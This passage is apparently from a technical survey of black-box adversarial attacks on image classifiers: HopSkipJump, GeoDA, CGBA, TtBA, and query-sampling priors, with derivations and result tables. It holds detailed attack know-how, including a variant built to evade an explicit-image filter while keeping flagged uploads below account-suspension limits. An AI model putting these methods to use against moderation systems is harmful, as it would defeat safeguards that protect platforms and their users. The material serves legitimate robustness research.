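With two classes, s is a multiple of g. The whole gradient then lies along s, and the formula divides it by a single number, ‖s‖² + γ. The direction is the same as in ordinary gradient descent and only the length of the step changes. If α is the learning rate, the length is

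α‖g‖ / ((1 − p)²‖g‖² + γ)

For ‖g‖ = 4 and γ = 0.01, this is 345α at p = 0.99, 23.5α at p = 0.9 and about α at the boundary, where p = 0.5. An ordinary gradient step has length 4α at every p. The Fisher term thus sets the step size, making steps long while the model is confident and short near the boundary. After clipping, a long step also moves most pixels to ±ε, which is the most effective ℓ∞ perturbation if the margin is linear.

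With more classes, the rank-one correction can change the step's direction, though not necessarily for the better. In the earlier example with "cat" at 0.909, "dog" at 0.090 and "fox" at 0.001, the ordinary gradient step points directly toward "dog". The correction turns it about three degrees away from "fox", which has the nearest boundary.

The white-box tests fit the step-size explanation. With exact gradients, natural gradient descent needed an average of 2.1 gradient computations on MNIST, 2.1 on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on ImageNet, compared with 4.9, 4.2 and 5.6 for ordinary projected gradient descent. An attack that succeeds after about two steps has little opportunity to benefit from a better direction at each step, and a longer first step could produce the same reduction.

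In the black-box version, the Fisher term may have little effect. The pseudocode draws unit vectors, but the formula for the gradient estimate lacks the factor d that unit vectors require. With 40 directions, this makes the estimated gradients about 350 times too short on CIFAR-10 and 3,300 times too short on ImageNet. The Fisher term exceeds the damping constant only if the true length of s is more than about 35 on CIFAR-10 or 330 on ImageNet. For comparison, the white-box perturbations in *ZOO* have an average length of 0.37, and a margin of 10 that closes over that distance has an average slope of 27. Unless the program rescales the estimates, the damped matrix is nearly γI on ImageNet, and the attack there is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of α/γ.

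The one-sided differences probably account for part of the advantage over NES. The attack gets 40 directions from 41 queries, while NES, with the settings that Ilyas and colleagues used, gets 25 from 50. That is nearly twice as many directions per query. Overall, the attack reduced the number of queries by factors of 2.3 to 3.2 on the three data sets.

A direct test of whether Fisher information helps would replace the Fisher matrix with the identity, keep everything else the same and tune the learning rate separately for each version. Zhao and colleagues instead report tests that vary the damping, the budget, the length of the random shifts and the network. Changing the damping also changes the step length, so these tests cannot separate the benefit of Fisher information from that of a better step size.

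## Finding the direction to the boundary from labels alone

Divergences require probabilities that change gradually with the input, but many services return only a label. If an outsider treats the label "cat" as a distribution with probability 1 on "cat" and 0 on everything else, the KL divergence between two queries is zero when their labels match and infinite when they differ, because the formula then divides by zero. A tiny change to an ordinary image almost never changes its label, so the estimated slopes and Fisher matrix are zero and the distance formulas return infinity.

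A small random step from a point on the decision boundary changes the label about half the time, and the label shows which side the step landed on. Averaging many such steps, with the sign reversed for those that land on one side, gives an estimate of the boundary normal. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses this estimate in an attack, and *GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) analyses it for boundaries that are nearly flat.

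### One full iteration

HopSkipJump looks for the smallest perturbation of an image x as follows:

1. Find any input with a different label. For an untargeted attack, blend x with random noise and increase the share of noise until the label changes. For a targeted attack, take an image of the target class.
2. Search the line between this input and x by repeated halving, and keep a point x_b that lies just across the boundary from x.
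3. Query x_b + δu_i for N random unit vectors u_i and a small radius δ. Set φ_i = +1 if the label has changed from that of x, and −1 if it hasn't.
4. Add up the vectors φ_i u_i and scale the sum to length one. The result, ŵ, is the estimated boundary normal.
5. Move from x_b along ŵ, halving the step until the new point has a changed label.
6. Search the line between the new point and x for the boundary, and go back to step 3.

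Step 5 moves away from x, but the line back to x then usually crosses the boundary at a closer point. Suppose x is at (0, 0) and the boundary is the horizontal line at height 1. The attack has reached the boundary at (3, 1), which is 3.16 from x. HopSkipJump's first step is as long as the current distance to x, so a step along the exact normal ends at (3, 4.16). The line from there to x crosses the boundary at (0.72, 1), only 1.23 from x.

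For ℓ2 distances, Chen and colleagues stop the binary search when the remaining interval is a fraction d^(−3/2) of the line, which takes only 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 26 for an ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels (d = 150,528). The search finds only one crossing, even if the line crosses the boundary several times. It also relies on the classifier always giving the same input the same label. When Chen and colleagues attacked a classifier that votes over randomly perturbed copies of each input, its labels near the boundary varied and the search became unstable, so they stopped it earlier.

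### Why the signs point along the normal

The derivation uses the half-space approximation, which treats the region of changed labels as everything on one side of a plane. Let w be the plane's unit normal, pointing away from x, and let each u_i be a standard normal vector in d dimensions. Only the direction of the sum matters, so these vectors work as well as unit vectors.

The plane passes through the boundary point, so it splits the distribution of random vectors in half. Rahmati and colleagues use the known mean and covariance of a Gaussian truncated this way. The vectors that change the label have mean √(2/π) w, or about 0.80w, and covariance I − (2/π)wwᵀ. The vectors that don't change it have mean of about −0.80w, so reversing their signs makes them equally useful. Rahmati and colleagues also give the mean for other query covariances, which the next section covers.

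The average of N signed vectors is therefore 0.80w plus a random error. The error's mean squared length is the trace of the covariance divided by N, or about d/N, and almost all of it is perpendicular to w. The expected cosine between the estimate and the true normal is then about

√(2/π) / √(2/π + d/N) = 1 / √(1 + πd/2N)

If the outsider moves from x along the estimated normal, they reach a flat boundary at the minimum distance divided by this cosine:

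| Queries N | Cosine, CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | Distance relative to minimum | Cosine, ImageNet (d = 150,528) | Distance relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 7.0 | 0.021 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 2.4 | 0.065 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 5.0 |

Coming within 10% of the minimum in a single step would take about 23,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 million on ImageNet.

If the outsider knew the exact slope along each random vector and used it as the weight, as in NES, the cosine would be 1/√(1 + d/N). With only labels at the boundary, the outsider needs just π/2, or about 1.6, times as many random vectors to reach the same cosine. NES uses two queries per vector and the label-based estimate uses one, so the label-based estimate is slightly better per query once the outsider has a boundary point.

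Rahmati and colleagues also prove a bound on the error that holds for any finite number of queries. With probability at least 1 − ε, the distance between the average of the signed vectors and its expected value is at most

√(tr(R)/N) + √(2λ log(1/ε)/N)

where R is the truncated covariance and λ its largest eigenvalue, which is 1. For 1,000 queries and ε = 0.05, the bound is 1.8 on CIFAR-10 and 12.3 on ImageNet. The vector to be estimated has length 0.80, so at these budgets the bound doesn't guarantee that the estimate points even roughly the right way. Reducing the first term to half the vector's length takes about 6.3 queries per input dimension.

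### How far from the boundary point to sample

A random vector of length δ moves the query only about δ/√d toward or away from the boundary. If binary search leaves x_b much further than that from the boundary, nearly all the queries return the same label and the average is mostly noise. If δ is too large, the boundary may bend within the sampled region.

Chen and colleagues set δ to 1/d times the distance from x to the point where the last binary search started. The typical movement toward the boundary then equals the largest gap that the search can leave. On a CIFAR-10 network, they also tested values of δ 10 and 100 times larger and smaller, and their original choice gave the highest average cosine between the estimated and true gradients. The formula they give for that test contains an extra factor of 10, which would make the gap at most a tenth of the typical movement.

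These radii are too small for 8-bit image files. For a distance of 2 on CIFAR-10, δ is about 0.00065, which changes each value by about 0.00001 when spread over all 3,072. An 8-bit file stores brightness in steps of 0.004, so saving the queries in that format would erase the random vectors. Someone who can only upload 8-bit files needs a much larger radius.

HopSkipJump also corrects for an uneven split of labels. It subtracts the average label φ̄ from every label before adding up the vectors:

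ŵ ∝ Σ_i (φ_i − φ̄) u_i

Suppose x_b lies one typical movement beyond the boundary. About 84% of queries then return a changed label, and φ̄ is 0.68. Without the correction, the sum contains 0.68 times the sum of all the random vectors, which has no preferred direction. Subtracting φ̄ nearly halves the variance of the noise and leaves the expected signal almost unchanged. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the cosine rises from 0.27 to 0.35. It would be 0.41 if x_b were exactly on the boundary. Chen and colleagues prove that the correction reduces the variance whenever the average label differs from zero by more than about 1/√N.

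Even with an ideal radius, about half of the queries return the original label. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, point out that this is a problem against a filter for explicit images, where each of these queries is a flagged upload. If a platform suspends an account after ten violations, the attacker loses it after about 20 queries. Their variant samples around a point further from the original class, which makes flagged queries rarer, and gives those queries more weight. It also divides the binary search interval unevenly so that fewer of the search queries are flagged.

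### What HopSkipJump converges to

Chen and colleagues prove that HopSkipJump's updates approach a point where the line from x meets the boundary at a right angle, as it does at the nearest boundary point. If r_t is the cosine of the angle between that line and the normal at iteration t, and the step length is the current distance times t^(−q) for some q between ½ and 1, then

1 − r_t ≤ c t^(q−1)

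for some constant c. The right-hand side shrinks to zero as t grows.

The proof assumes two classes, a smooth boundary and access to the exact gradient, so it does not cover the error from estimating the normal with a limited number of labels. The attack uses q = ½, just outside the range in the theorem. A separate theorem shows that the expected estimate points along the true gradient as δ goes to zero, but a single estimate can still have a large error.

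A right angle also doesn't guarantee that the point is the nearest one. If the boundary has several dips toward x, a line from x can meet the boundary at a right angle in each. Chen and colleagues suggest that targeted attacks sometimes get trapped this way because they start from an arbitrary image of the target class.

In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each of the smaller data sets and 100 from ImageNet. They used 100√t random vectors in iteration t. The table gives median ℓ2 distances, with Boundary Attack, the earlier label-only method, for comparison:

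| Data and network | Goal | HopSkipJump, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | Boundary Attack, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | Untargeted | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | Targeted | 3.26 | 2.24 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Untargeted | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Targeted | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
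| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 | 40.92 |

On MNIST, the two attacks end at almost the same distance, but HopSkipJump reaches it sooner. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump was still finding shorter perturbations after 25,000 queries, so its median distances depend heavily on the query budget.

An ℓ∞ version steps along the sign of each entry of ŵ. Its median untargeted distance on ImageNet fell from 0.057 at 1,000 queries to 0.007 at 20,000.

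### The error that more queries do not remove

GeoDA takes a more direct step than HopSkipJump by starting from x itself and moving along the estimated normal until the label changes. If the boundary is flat and the estimated normal is exact, this single step reaches the nearest boundary point.

On a curved boundary, the normal at x_b differs from the normal at the nearest boundary point, so moving from x along even a perfectly estimated normal misses that point. Suppose the original class fills a ball of radius 2, and x lies inside it, 1 from the edge. If the direction from x to x_b is 60 degrees from the direction to the nearest boundary point, x_b is 1.30 from x. Moving from x along the exact normal at x_b reaches the boundary at a distance of 1.09. That is still 9% too long, and more queries at x_b would not reduce this error.

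Finding the normal again at the new boundary point reduces the distance to 1.02, and repeating this once more reduces it to 1.01. For a spherical boundary of radius R, each round multiplies the sine of the angular error by the current distance divided by R. As the distance approaches its minimum r, each round therefore multiplies the excess distance by about (r/R)², which is ¼ in the example.

Rahmati and colleagues use this relation to prove that GeoDA converges to the minimum ℓ2 distance if the boundary's radius of curvature R exceeds the image's distance r from it (κr < 1, where κ = 1/R is the curvature). The proof assumes unlimited queries in each round and models the boundary as a circular arc, so it doesn't cover a boundary with several dips. The proof's formula for the rate of convergence has an extra factor of (R − r)/(R + r), which would give 1/12 in the example instead of ¼.

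Curvature can also waste queries. Random vectors with standard deviation σ per pixel move a query by about σ along the normal, while their sideways movement changes the query's distance to the boundary by about σ²dκ̄/2, where κ̄ is the curvature averaged over all d directions. With σ = 0.0002 on ImageNet, if the boundary bent in every direction with a radius of 2, this change would be about 7.5σ, and practically every query would return a changed label. GeoDA therefore depends on low mean curvature, which earlier studies had found near ordinary images. The mean can be low even if the boundary bends sharply in a few of the 150,528 directions.

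### Dividing the queries among the rounds

With a limited budget, more rounds reduce the error from curvature but leave fewer queries for each estimate. Rahmati and colleagues bound the combined error after T rounds by adding a sampling term to the convergence result:

γ Σ_t λ^(T−t) r_t / √N_t

Here λ is the factor by which the excess distance shrinks per round, r_t is the distance in round t, N_t is the number of queries in that round, and γ is about √d. Errors in early rounds matter less because later rounds shrink them. The sum is smallest when each round gets λ^(−2/3) times as many queries as the one before.

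The bound is very loose. For 1,000 queries on ImageNet, γ/√N is about 12, so the guaranteed range for the distance extends below zero. But when the boundary is flat and there are few queries relative to d, the excess distance also falls roughly as 1/√N under the alignment formula, which supports the division of queries derived from the bound.

Rahmati and colleagues chose λ = 0.6 by trying several values on ten images, so it doesn't measure the boundary's curvature. With this value, each round gets about 1.4 times as many queries as the last. If the first round gets 70 queries, a budget of 20,000 lasts 14 rounds, and the final round gets about 5,900.

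That last estimate largely determines GeoDA's result, because every step starts again from x and uses only the newest normal. HopSkipJump instead adds the new normal to its current direction, so it keeps information from earlier rounds. Rahmati and colleagues suggest averaging in earlier normals as a possible improvement to GeoDA.

### Searching along a semicircle

*CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) searches along a semicircle instead of a straight line. The semicircle lies in the plane that contains x, the current boundary point x_b and the estimated normal, and its diameter is the segment from x to x_b.

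Any point on a semicircle forms a right angle with the two ends of the diameter. If the boundary is flat, it appears in the plane as a straight line through x_b, so the semicircle meets it at the foot of the perpendicular from x, which is the nearest boundary point in the plane. The search therefore finds this point even when the estimated normal is inaccurate, whereas GeoDA moves along the estimated normal. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) traces the idea back to GeoDA's assumption of a flat boundary.

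CGBA finds the crossing by trying angles of 45 degrees, 67.5 degrees and so on from the line to x_b until the original label returns, then repeatedly halving the range of angles. If D is the distance from x to x_b, a point at angle ψ on the semicircle is D cos ψ from x, so the new boundary point is never further from x than the old one, whatever the boundary's shape. A straight ray along a poor estimate of the normal can lead to a more distant point or miss a narrow region of changed labels.

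The semicircle also combines information from different rounds efficiently. On a flat boundary, 20 rounds of 1,000 queries on ImageNet would raise the cosine from 0.065 to 0.28 and reduce the distance from 15 to 3.6 times the minimum, the same as a single estimate from 20,000 queries. On a curved boundary, repeated rounds have the advantage of measuring the normal closer to the nearest point.

The CGBA-H variant handles sharply curved boundaries. It starts near the estimated normal and halves the angle toward x_b until it finds a point on the semicircle with a changed label. It then searches from that point along the straight line toward x.

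Reza and colleagues plotted the boundary in such planes for five untargeted and five targeted attacks. The boundaries were nearly flat in the untargeted cases and strongly curved around a narrow target region in the targeted ones. Ten plots are a small sample, but the attacks' results fit this pattern. With 20,000 queries on ResNet-50, the median distance in targeted attacks was 4.03 for CGBA-H, 5.38 for CGBA and 7.99 for HopSkipJump.

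The starting point also matters. For targeted attacks, trying 50 images of the target class instead of one reduced the initial distance from about 85 to less than 55, but used around 110 extra queries.

### Comparing the attacks on ImageNet

Three papers report median ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues used 100 images from ten classes, Rahmati and colleagues 350 random images, and Reza and colleagues 1,000. "Low-frequency" means that the attack samples only smooth patterns, which reduces the number of dimensions:

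| Attack | Tested by | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Chen and colleagues | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| HopSkipJump | Rahmati and colleagues | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 |
| HopSkipJump | Reza and colleagues | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 |
| GeoDA, all dimensions | Rahmati and colleagues | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 |
| GeoDA, low-frequency | Rahmati and colleagues | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 |
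| GeoDA, low-frequency | Reza and colleagues | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 |
| CGBA, low-frequency | Reza and colleagues | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 |
| CGBA-H, low-frequency | Reza and colleagues | 5.78 | 1.51 | 0.62 |

At 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median distance is more than twice as large in the later tests as in the original paper. Different images and trained weights may explain the gap, so distances from different papers are not directly comparable. GeoDA beats HopSkipJump at every budget in its own paper, but loses to it at 20,000 queries in the tests by Reza and colleagues. The GeoDA paper is also inconsistent about whether its largest budget is 10,000 or 20,000 queries. A second table lists the same three medians for all dimensions under budgets of 500, 2,000 and 10,000 queries, but the 14 rounds that the main table reports for the largest budget fit 20,000 better.

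CGBA's distances are about a third of HopSkipJump's at 20,000 queries, but part of this gain could come from sampling fewer dimensions. Reza and colleagues also ran CGBA on 100 images with 84,672 dimensions, more than half of the total, instead of the usual 9,408. This raised its median distance at 10,000 queries from 0.88 to 1.19. HopSkipJump's median at 10,000 queries was 2.49 on a larger set of images, so CGBA's semicircular search probably accounts for much of the improvement.

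Changing only the endpoint of a straight step seems to help much less. *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (2021) keeps the estimated normal but moves to a calculated tangent point. Its untargeted attack on a PyramidNet-272 reached a distance of 1.275 with 1,000 queries and 0.226 with 10,000, compared with 1.279 and 0.227 for HopSkipJump.

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that HopSkipJump outperformed CGBA in untargeted attacks on a DenseNet-121, on both reported scores, from 2,500 queries on.

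It is also unclear how adversarial training affects the boundary's curvature. CGBA performed well against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and Reza and colleagues suggest that adversarial training flattens the boundary. But the tangent-point paper cites evidence that overfitting during adversarial training makes the boundary considerably more curved.

### The two-thirds rule

*TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) also combines the current direction with the estimated normal, but chooses the weight k on the normal by a different rule. As k increases from 0, where the direction is unchanged, the distance to the boundary along the combined direction typically falls and then rises. The attack uses binary search to find k_bridge, the value at which the distance returns to what it was at k = 0, and sets k to two thirds of k_bridge.

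If the distance fell and rose symmetrically, the best weight would be half of k_bridge. The two-thirds rule comes from experiments and suggests that the curve is usually lopsided. The rule doesn't require estimating the curvature, because the boundary's shape affects k_bridge.

TtBA also tries to detect and escape dips that aren't the nearest one, a problem that HopSkipJump's convergence result leaves open. It detects them using the boundary's curvature, according to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Wang and colleagues tested TtBA on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and report better results than earlier targeted and untargeted attacks on most of the data sets and networks.

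## Choosing the covariance of the random queries

In HopSkipJump's basic form, the random vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, so 1,000 queries on an ImageNet image are spread over 150,528 dimensions. An outsider who expects the boundary normal to be a smooth pattern, or to resemble another model's gradient, can choose the query covariance Σ to concentrate the queries in directions where the normal probably lies. A good Σ gives a much better estimate from the same number of labels, but unequal variances also skew the estimate.

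### Bias and noise

Suppose an attacker draws random vectors with covariance Σ at a boundary point with unit normal w, flips the sign of those that leave the label unchanged, and averages them all. Rahmati and colleagues point out that on a flat boundary this average points along Σw, which is the direction of w if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix. If w = (0.6, 0.8) and Σ is diagonal with variances 4 and 1, the average points along (2.4, 0.8), about 35 degrees away from w.

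With the sampling error included, the cosine between the estimate and the true normal after N queries is given by

cos² ≈ (wᵀΣw)² / [wᵀΣ²w + (π/2N) · tr(Σ) · wᵀΣw]

The first term in the denominator doesn't depend on N and accounts for the bias. The second is sampling noise, which grows with tr(Σ), the total variance over all directions. Setting Σ = I gives the alignment formula from the previous section. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) derives almost the same expression for attackers who see probabilities, with 1/N in place of π/2N.

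*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) also assumes that the attacker sees probabilities. It proves that isotropic sampling, which treats all directions alike, is close to optimal if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Any large reduction in queries therefore requires an assumption about where the gradient lies.

### Undoing the bias

If Σ has full rank, multiplying the average by Σ⁻¹ turns Σw back into w. With enough queries this removes the bias, but with a realistic number it usually makes the estimate worse.

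Suppose the random queries have a variance of 10 along 16,875 directions of an ImageNet image and 1 along the other 133,653, and half of the normal's squared length lies in the high-variance directions. With 1,000 queries, the average has a cosine of 0.107 with the normal, compared with 0.065 for isotropic sampling. Multiplying the average by Σ⁻¹ reduces the cosine to 0.029, because it shrinks the high-variance directions, which contain most of the signal, and leaves the noise in the others at full size. The corrected estimate is better than the uncorrected one only after about 1.6 million queries.

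If Σ has low rank, no correction is possible, because the random vectors all lie in a subspace, and two normals that differ only in their components orthogonal to it produce the same label for every query.

### Low-frequency patterns

The discrete cosine transform writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of brightness to fine checkerboards. Rahmati and colleagues sample only the m patterns s₁, …, s_m with the lowest frequencies:

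Σ = (1/m) Σ_i s_i s_iᵀ

This choice assumes that the boundary normal is mostly smooth, and m is the only parameter the attacker has to fit. *QEBA* (2020) describes the general version for attacks that see only labels. It draws a low-dimensional Gaussian vector v, multiplies it by a matrix W whose columns span the chosen subspace, and adds Wv to the boundary point. Besides low frequencies, the paper considers spatial subspaces and "intrinsic components".

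Let s be the share of the normal's length that lies inside the subspace, meaning the length of its projection. The formula then gives

cos ≈ s / √(1 + πm/2N)

The 75 × 75 lowest frequencies in each of three colour channels span a subspace of 16,875 dimensions. With 1,000 queries, the cosine between the estimated and true normals is 0.19s, where s is the length of the unit normal's projection onto the subspace. Isotropic sampling reaches 0.065, so the subspace gives a better estimate only if s exceeds about 0.34. For a normal pointing in a random direction, s would be about √(16,875/150,528), or 0.335. At this budget, almost any subspace containing more of the normal than expected by chance would therefore improve the estimate.

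The required share rises with the number of queries:

| Queries N | Cosine, all 150,528 dimensions | Cosine, 16,875 dimensions | Share needed for the subspace to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.061s | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.19s | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.52s | 0.38 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.89s | 0.61 |

With a share of 0.6, sampling queries from the subspace gives a distance of about 9 times the minimum after 1,000 queries, compared with 15 times for isotropic sampling, but it does slightly worse than isotropic sampling after 100,000. If the attack also moves only within the subspace, its perturbation can never be shorter than 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times the minimum when the boundary is flat.

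GeoDA's ℓ2 results follow this pattern. Restricting the queries to low frequencies shortened the median perturbation by 31% at 1,000 queries but only 5% at 20,000. If the subspace had 16,875 dimensions and the flat-boundary formula held, these gains would correspond to shares of roughly 0.5 and 0.4. The ℓ∞ results don't show the same decline, as the restriction reduced the median from 0.053 to 0.022 at 1,000 queries and from 0.009 to 0.003 at 20,000.

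### A direction borrowed from another model

An outsider with full access to a different model can compute a normal or gradient there and sample more heavily along it. If g is now the unit vector borrowed from that model, Rahmati and colleagues use

Σ = βI + (1 − β)ggᵀ

The average then points along βw + (1 − β)(g · w)g. Using g assumes that perturbations transfer between models, so that g has a noticeable cosine similarity with w. Rahmati and colleagues computed g with DeepFool on a ResNet-34 and attacked a ResNet-50. They found that g improved the estimate, but left the attacker to choose β according to confidence in g.

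The choice of β matters in high dimensions. Suppose g has a cosine of 0.2 with the normal. With 1,000 queries and β = 0.5, the estimate has a cosine of 0.066, hardly better than the isotropic 0.065, because the βI term still adds noise in all 150,528 directions. With β = 0.001, the cosine rises to 0.18, which is still below the 0.2 that g provides without any queries. At this β, sampling improves on g alone only after about 4,900 queries.

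Cheng and colleagues calculate the best weight for the borrowed direction g, using the classifier's output probabilities. One extra query measures the slope along g, and ten random directions give a rough estimate of the gradient's length, which they update every ten steps. Dividing the slope by the length gives the cosine of the angle between g and the gradient. With 50 queries per step on Inception-v3, g gets no weight if the cosine is below about 0.002, and the method skips those queries and uses g alone if it is above about 0.019.

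They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with gradients borrowed from a ResNet-152. They also tested a subspace of 7,500 dimensions, made by enlarging 50 × 50 noise images. The table gives the average number of queries per successful attack:

| Sampling | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 1,309 | 749 | 673 |
| Borrowed gradient, fixed weight of 0.05 | 1,021 | 624 | 511 |
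| Borrowed gradient, calculated weight | 745 | 331 | 265 |
| Subspace | 910 | 372 | 429 |
| Subspace and borrowed gradient | 649 | 250 | 232 |

Each version succeeded on at least 97% of the images, but the ℓ2 budget was 16.4 for Inception-v3 and 12.3 for the other two networks, so a success gives little information about the minimum distance. Cheng and colleagues also found that the borrowed gradient became less useful as the attack proceeded and that its calculated weight fell accordingly. A search for the minimum-norm perturbation continues long after the first success, so it may benefit less from the borrowed gradient than these attacks did.

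### Earlier gradients and neighbouring pixels

Bandits, the attack in *Prior Convictions*, uses two regularities in the gradient and needs no second model to do so. First, the gradient changes slowly during an attack. Along the path of an NES attack on ImageNet, the gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Second, the gradient tends to have similar values at neighbouring pixels.

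The attack keeps a running estimate v of the gradient and updates it with two queries per step:

v ← v + η · [L(x + ε(v + δu)) − L(x + ε(v − δu))] / (δε) · u

L is the loss that the attack is meant to increase, u is a random vector, and η, ε and δ are fixed step sizes. (The printed pseudocode has the opposite sign, which would move v away from the gradient.) The attack then moves the image a little along v and repeats the update from the new position. The earlier gradients determine where each estimate starts but don't affect the query covariance. The pixel assumption does affect it, because all the pixels in each k × k tile receive the same random value, which reduces the number of dimensions by a factor of k².

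Ilyas and colleagues tested the tile assumption by averaging true gradients over each tile and measuring the cosine between the result and the original gradient. This cosine equals the share s for the tile subspace. Over 5,000 ImageNet images, it stayed fairly high even for large tiles, whereas a gradient with no spatial structure would give about 1/k. But these were gradients of the loss at ordinary images, and the normal at a distant boundary point may be less smooth.

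They then attacked 10,000 images on Inception-v3 with at most 10,000 queries each:

| Attack | Failures, ℓ2 | Average queries, ℓ2 | Failures, ℓ∞ | Average queries, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 34.4% | 2,938 | 22.2% | 1,735 |
| Bandits, earlier gradients only | 30.4% | 2,690 | 11.6% | 1,781 |
| Bandits, earlier gradients and tiles | 15.5% | 1,858 | 4.6% | 1,117 |

Under ℓ2, most of the improvement came from the tiles. The averages cover only successful attacks, so they include harder images for the versions that fail less often. On the images where NES succeeded, the full version of Bandits needed 999 queries under ℓ2, about a third as many as NES. The figure in the paper's text is a fifth, which doesn't match its table.

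### A Markov random field over the gradient

Tiles make the slopes within a square identical and leave the squares unrelated. *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Sahu, Shukla and Kolter, 2020) instead estimates from queries how strongly neighbouring slopes are related. It models the gradient as a draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and inverse covariance Λ. In the simplest version, Λ has a on the diagonal, b for each pair of adjacent pixels, and zeros elsewhere. This is a Gaussian Markov random field, in which each slope depends directly only on its neighbours.

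To fit a and b, they measure slopes along 10 random directions for each of 10 images, turn each slope into a crude gradient estimate, and minimise

tr(SΛ) − log det Λ

where S is the average of the outer products of these estimates. The same few numbers then serve for every later image, which adds about 0.2 queries per image over 1,000 attacks.

For an ImageNet network, Λ has more than 22 billion entries. But every pixel has the same relation to its neighbours, so multiplying by Λ is the same as sliding a small filter over the image. The Fourier transform makes such a matrix diagonal, which cuts the computation for an n × n image from about n⁶ steps to n² log n.

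The gradient estimate is the mean of the distribution after taking the query results into account:

ĝ = (Λ + XᵀX/σ²)⁻¹ Xᵀℓ/σ²

The rows of X are the changes made to the image, ℓ lists the resulting changes in the loss, and σ² is the assumed error variance. Λ⁻¹ is a covariance of the gradient, so it plays a different role from Σ. It can still guide the choice of queries, and Sahu and colleagues query along the low-frequency Fourier patterns, where the gradient's variance is largest.

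With these patterns as queries, the formula multiplies each measured slope by t²/(t² + σ²λ) and sets all unmeasured frequencies to zero. Here t is the step length and λ is the entry of the diagonalised Λ for that slope's frequency. The method therefore restricts the gradient estimate to a low-frequency subspace and gives more weight to smoother patterns. The fitted values for MNIST imply that the gradient's variance is about 24 times as large for the smoothest pattern as for the finest checkerboard.

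On ImageNet, Sahu and colleagues took a single step along the sign of the estimated gradient, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries. The table shows success rates, with average queries per success in brackets. Parsimonious is an attack that searches over combinations of pixel changes:

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 72.5% (453) | 55.7% (464) | 45.0% (448) |
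| NES with Fourier patterns | 84.4% (395) | 70.5% (406) | 53.6% (418) |
| Bandits | 85.8% (141) | 77.5% (190) | 68.4% (204) |
| Markov random field | 95.2% (57) | 92.0% (84) | 75.0% (170) |
| Parsimonious | 99.1% (165) | 97.3% (179) | 79.9% (254) |

On MNIST, the attack overtook one step along the sign of the true gradient after about 75 queries. No estimate could do better than the true gradient in a linear model, so the networks must be noticeably nonlinear within the budget. A smoothed estimate from longer steps probably describes the average slope over that range better than the exact slope at the starting point does. When Sahu and colleagues replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix, the attack did worse than the true-gradient step at every budget.

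### Adapting the covariance during the search

An attacker can also adjust Σ as results come in. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) queries a batch of random points, moves the centre of the next batch toward the best ones, and increases the variance along the directions that led to them. Sahu and colleagues mention CMA-ES as a possible black-box attack but don't test it. A full covariance matrix for an ImageNet image has about 11 billion distinct entries, so an attacker would have to limit Σ to a diagonal matrix or a few directions.

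Labels from a single flat stretch of boundary don't show which variances to change, because if u changes the label then −u doesn't, and both have the same outer product uuᵀ. The successful vectors therefore have the same average outer product as the whole batch, and only their mean reveals the normal. CMA-ES could still use the means of earlier batches, which would resemble the formula for a borrowed direction with g taken from the previous round. Rahmati and colleagues suggest this as an extension of GeoDA.

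Hessian-aware sampling uses an estimate H of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. *AdvMind* (2020), a paper on inferring a black-box attacker's goal, describes an estimator that multiplies each random vector by the inverse square root of H. The query covariance is then H⁻¹, and the average estimate points along H⁻¹ times the gradient. This bias is deliberate, since it gives the direction of Newton's method, which takes long steps where the loss is nearly straight and short ones where it bends sharply.

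The Newton direction suits an attacker who wants to change the loss quickly, but it generally isn't normal to the decision boundary. In a network whose logits are piecewise linear, the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss is the Fisher matrix JᵀBJ, where J is the Jacobian of the logits and B is the label covariance. This sampling therefore estimates the same direction that the natural gradient attack uses, and with two classes it would mostly change the length of the step.

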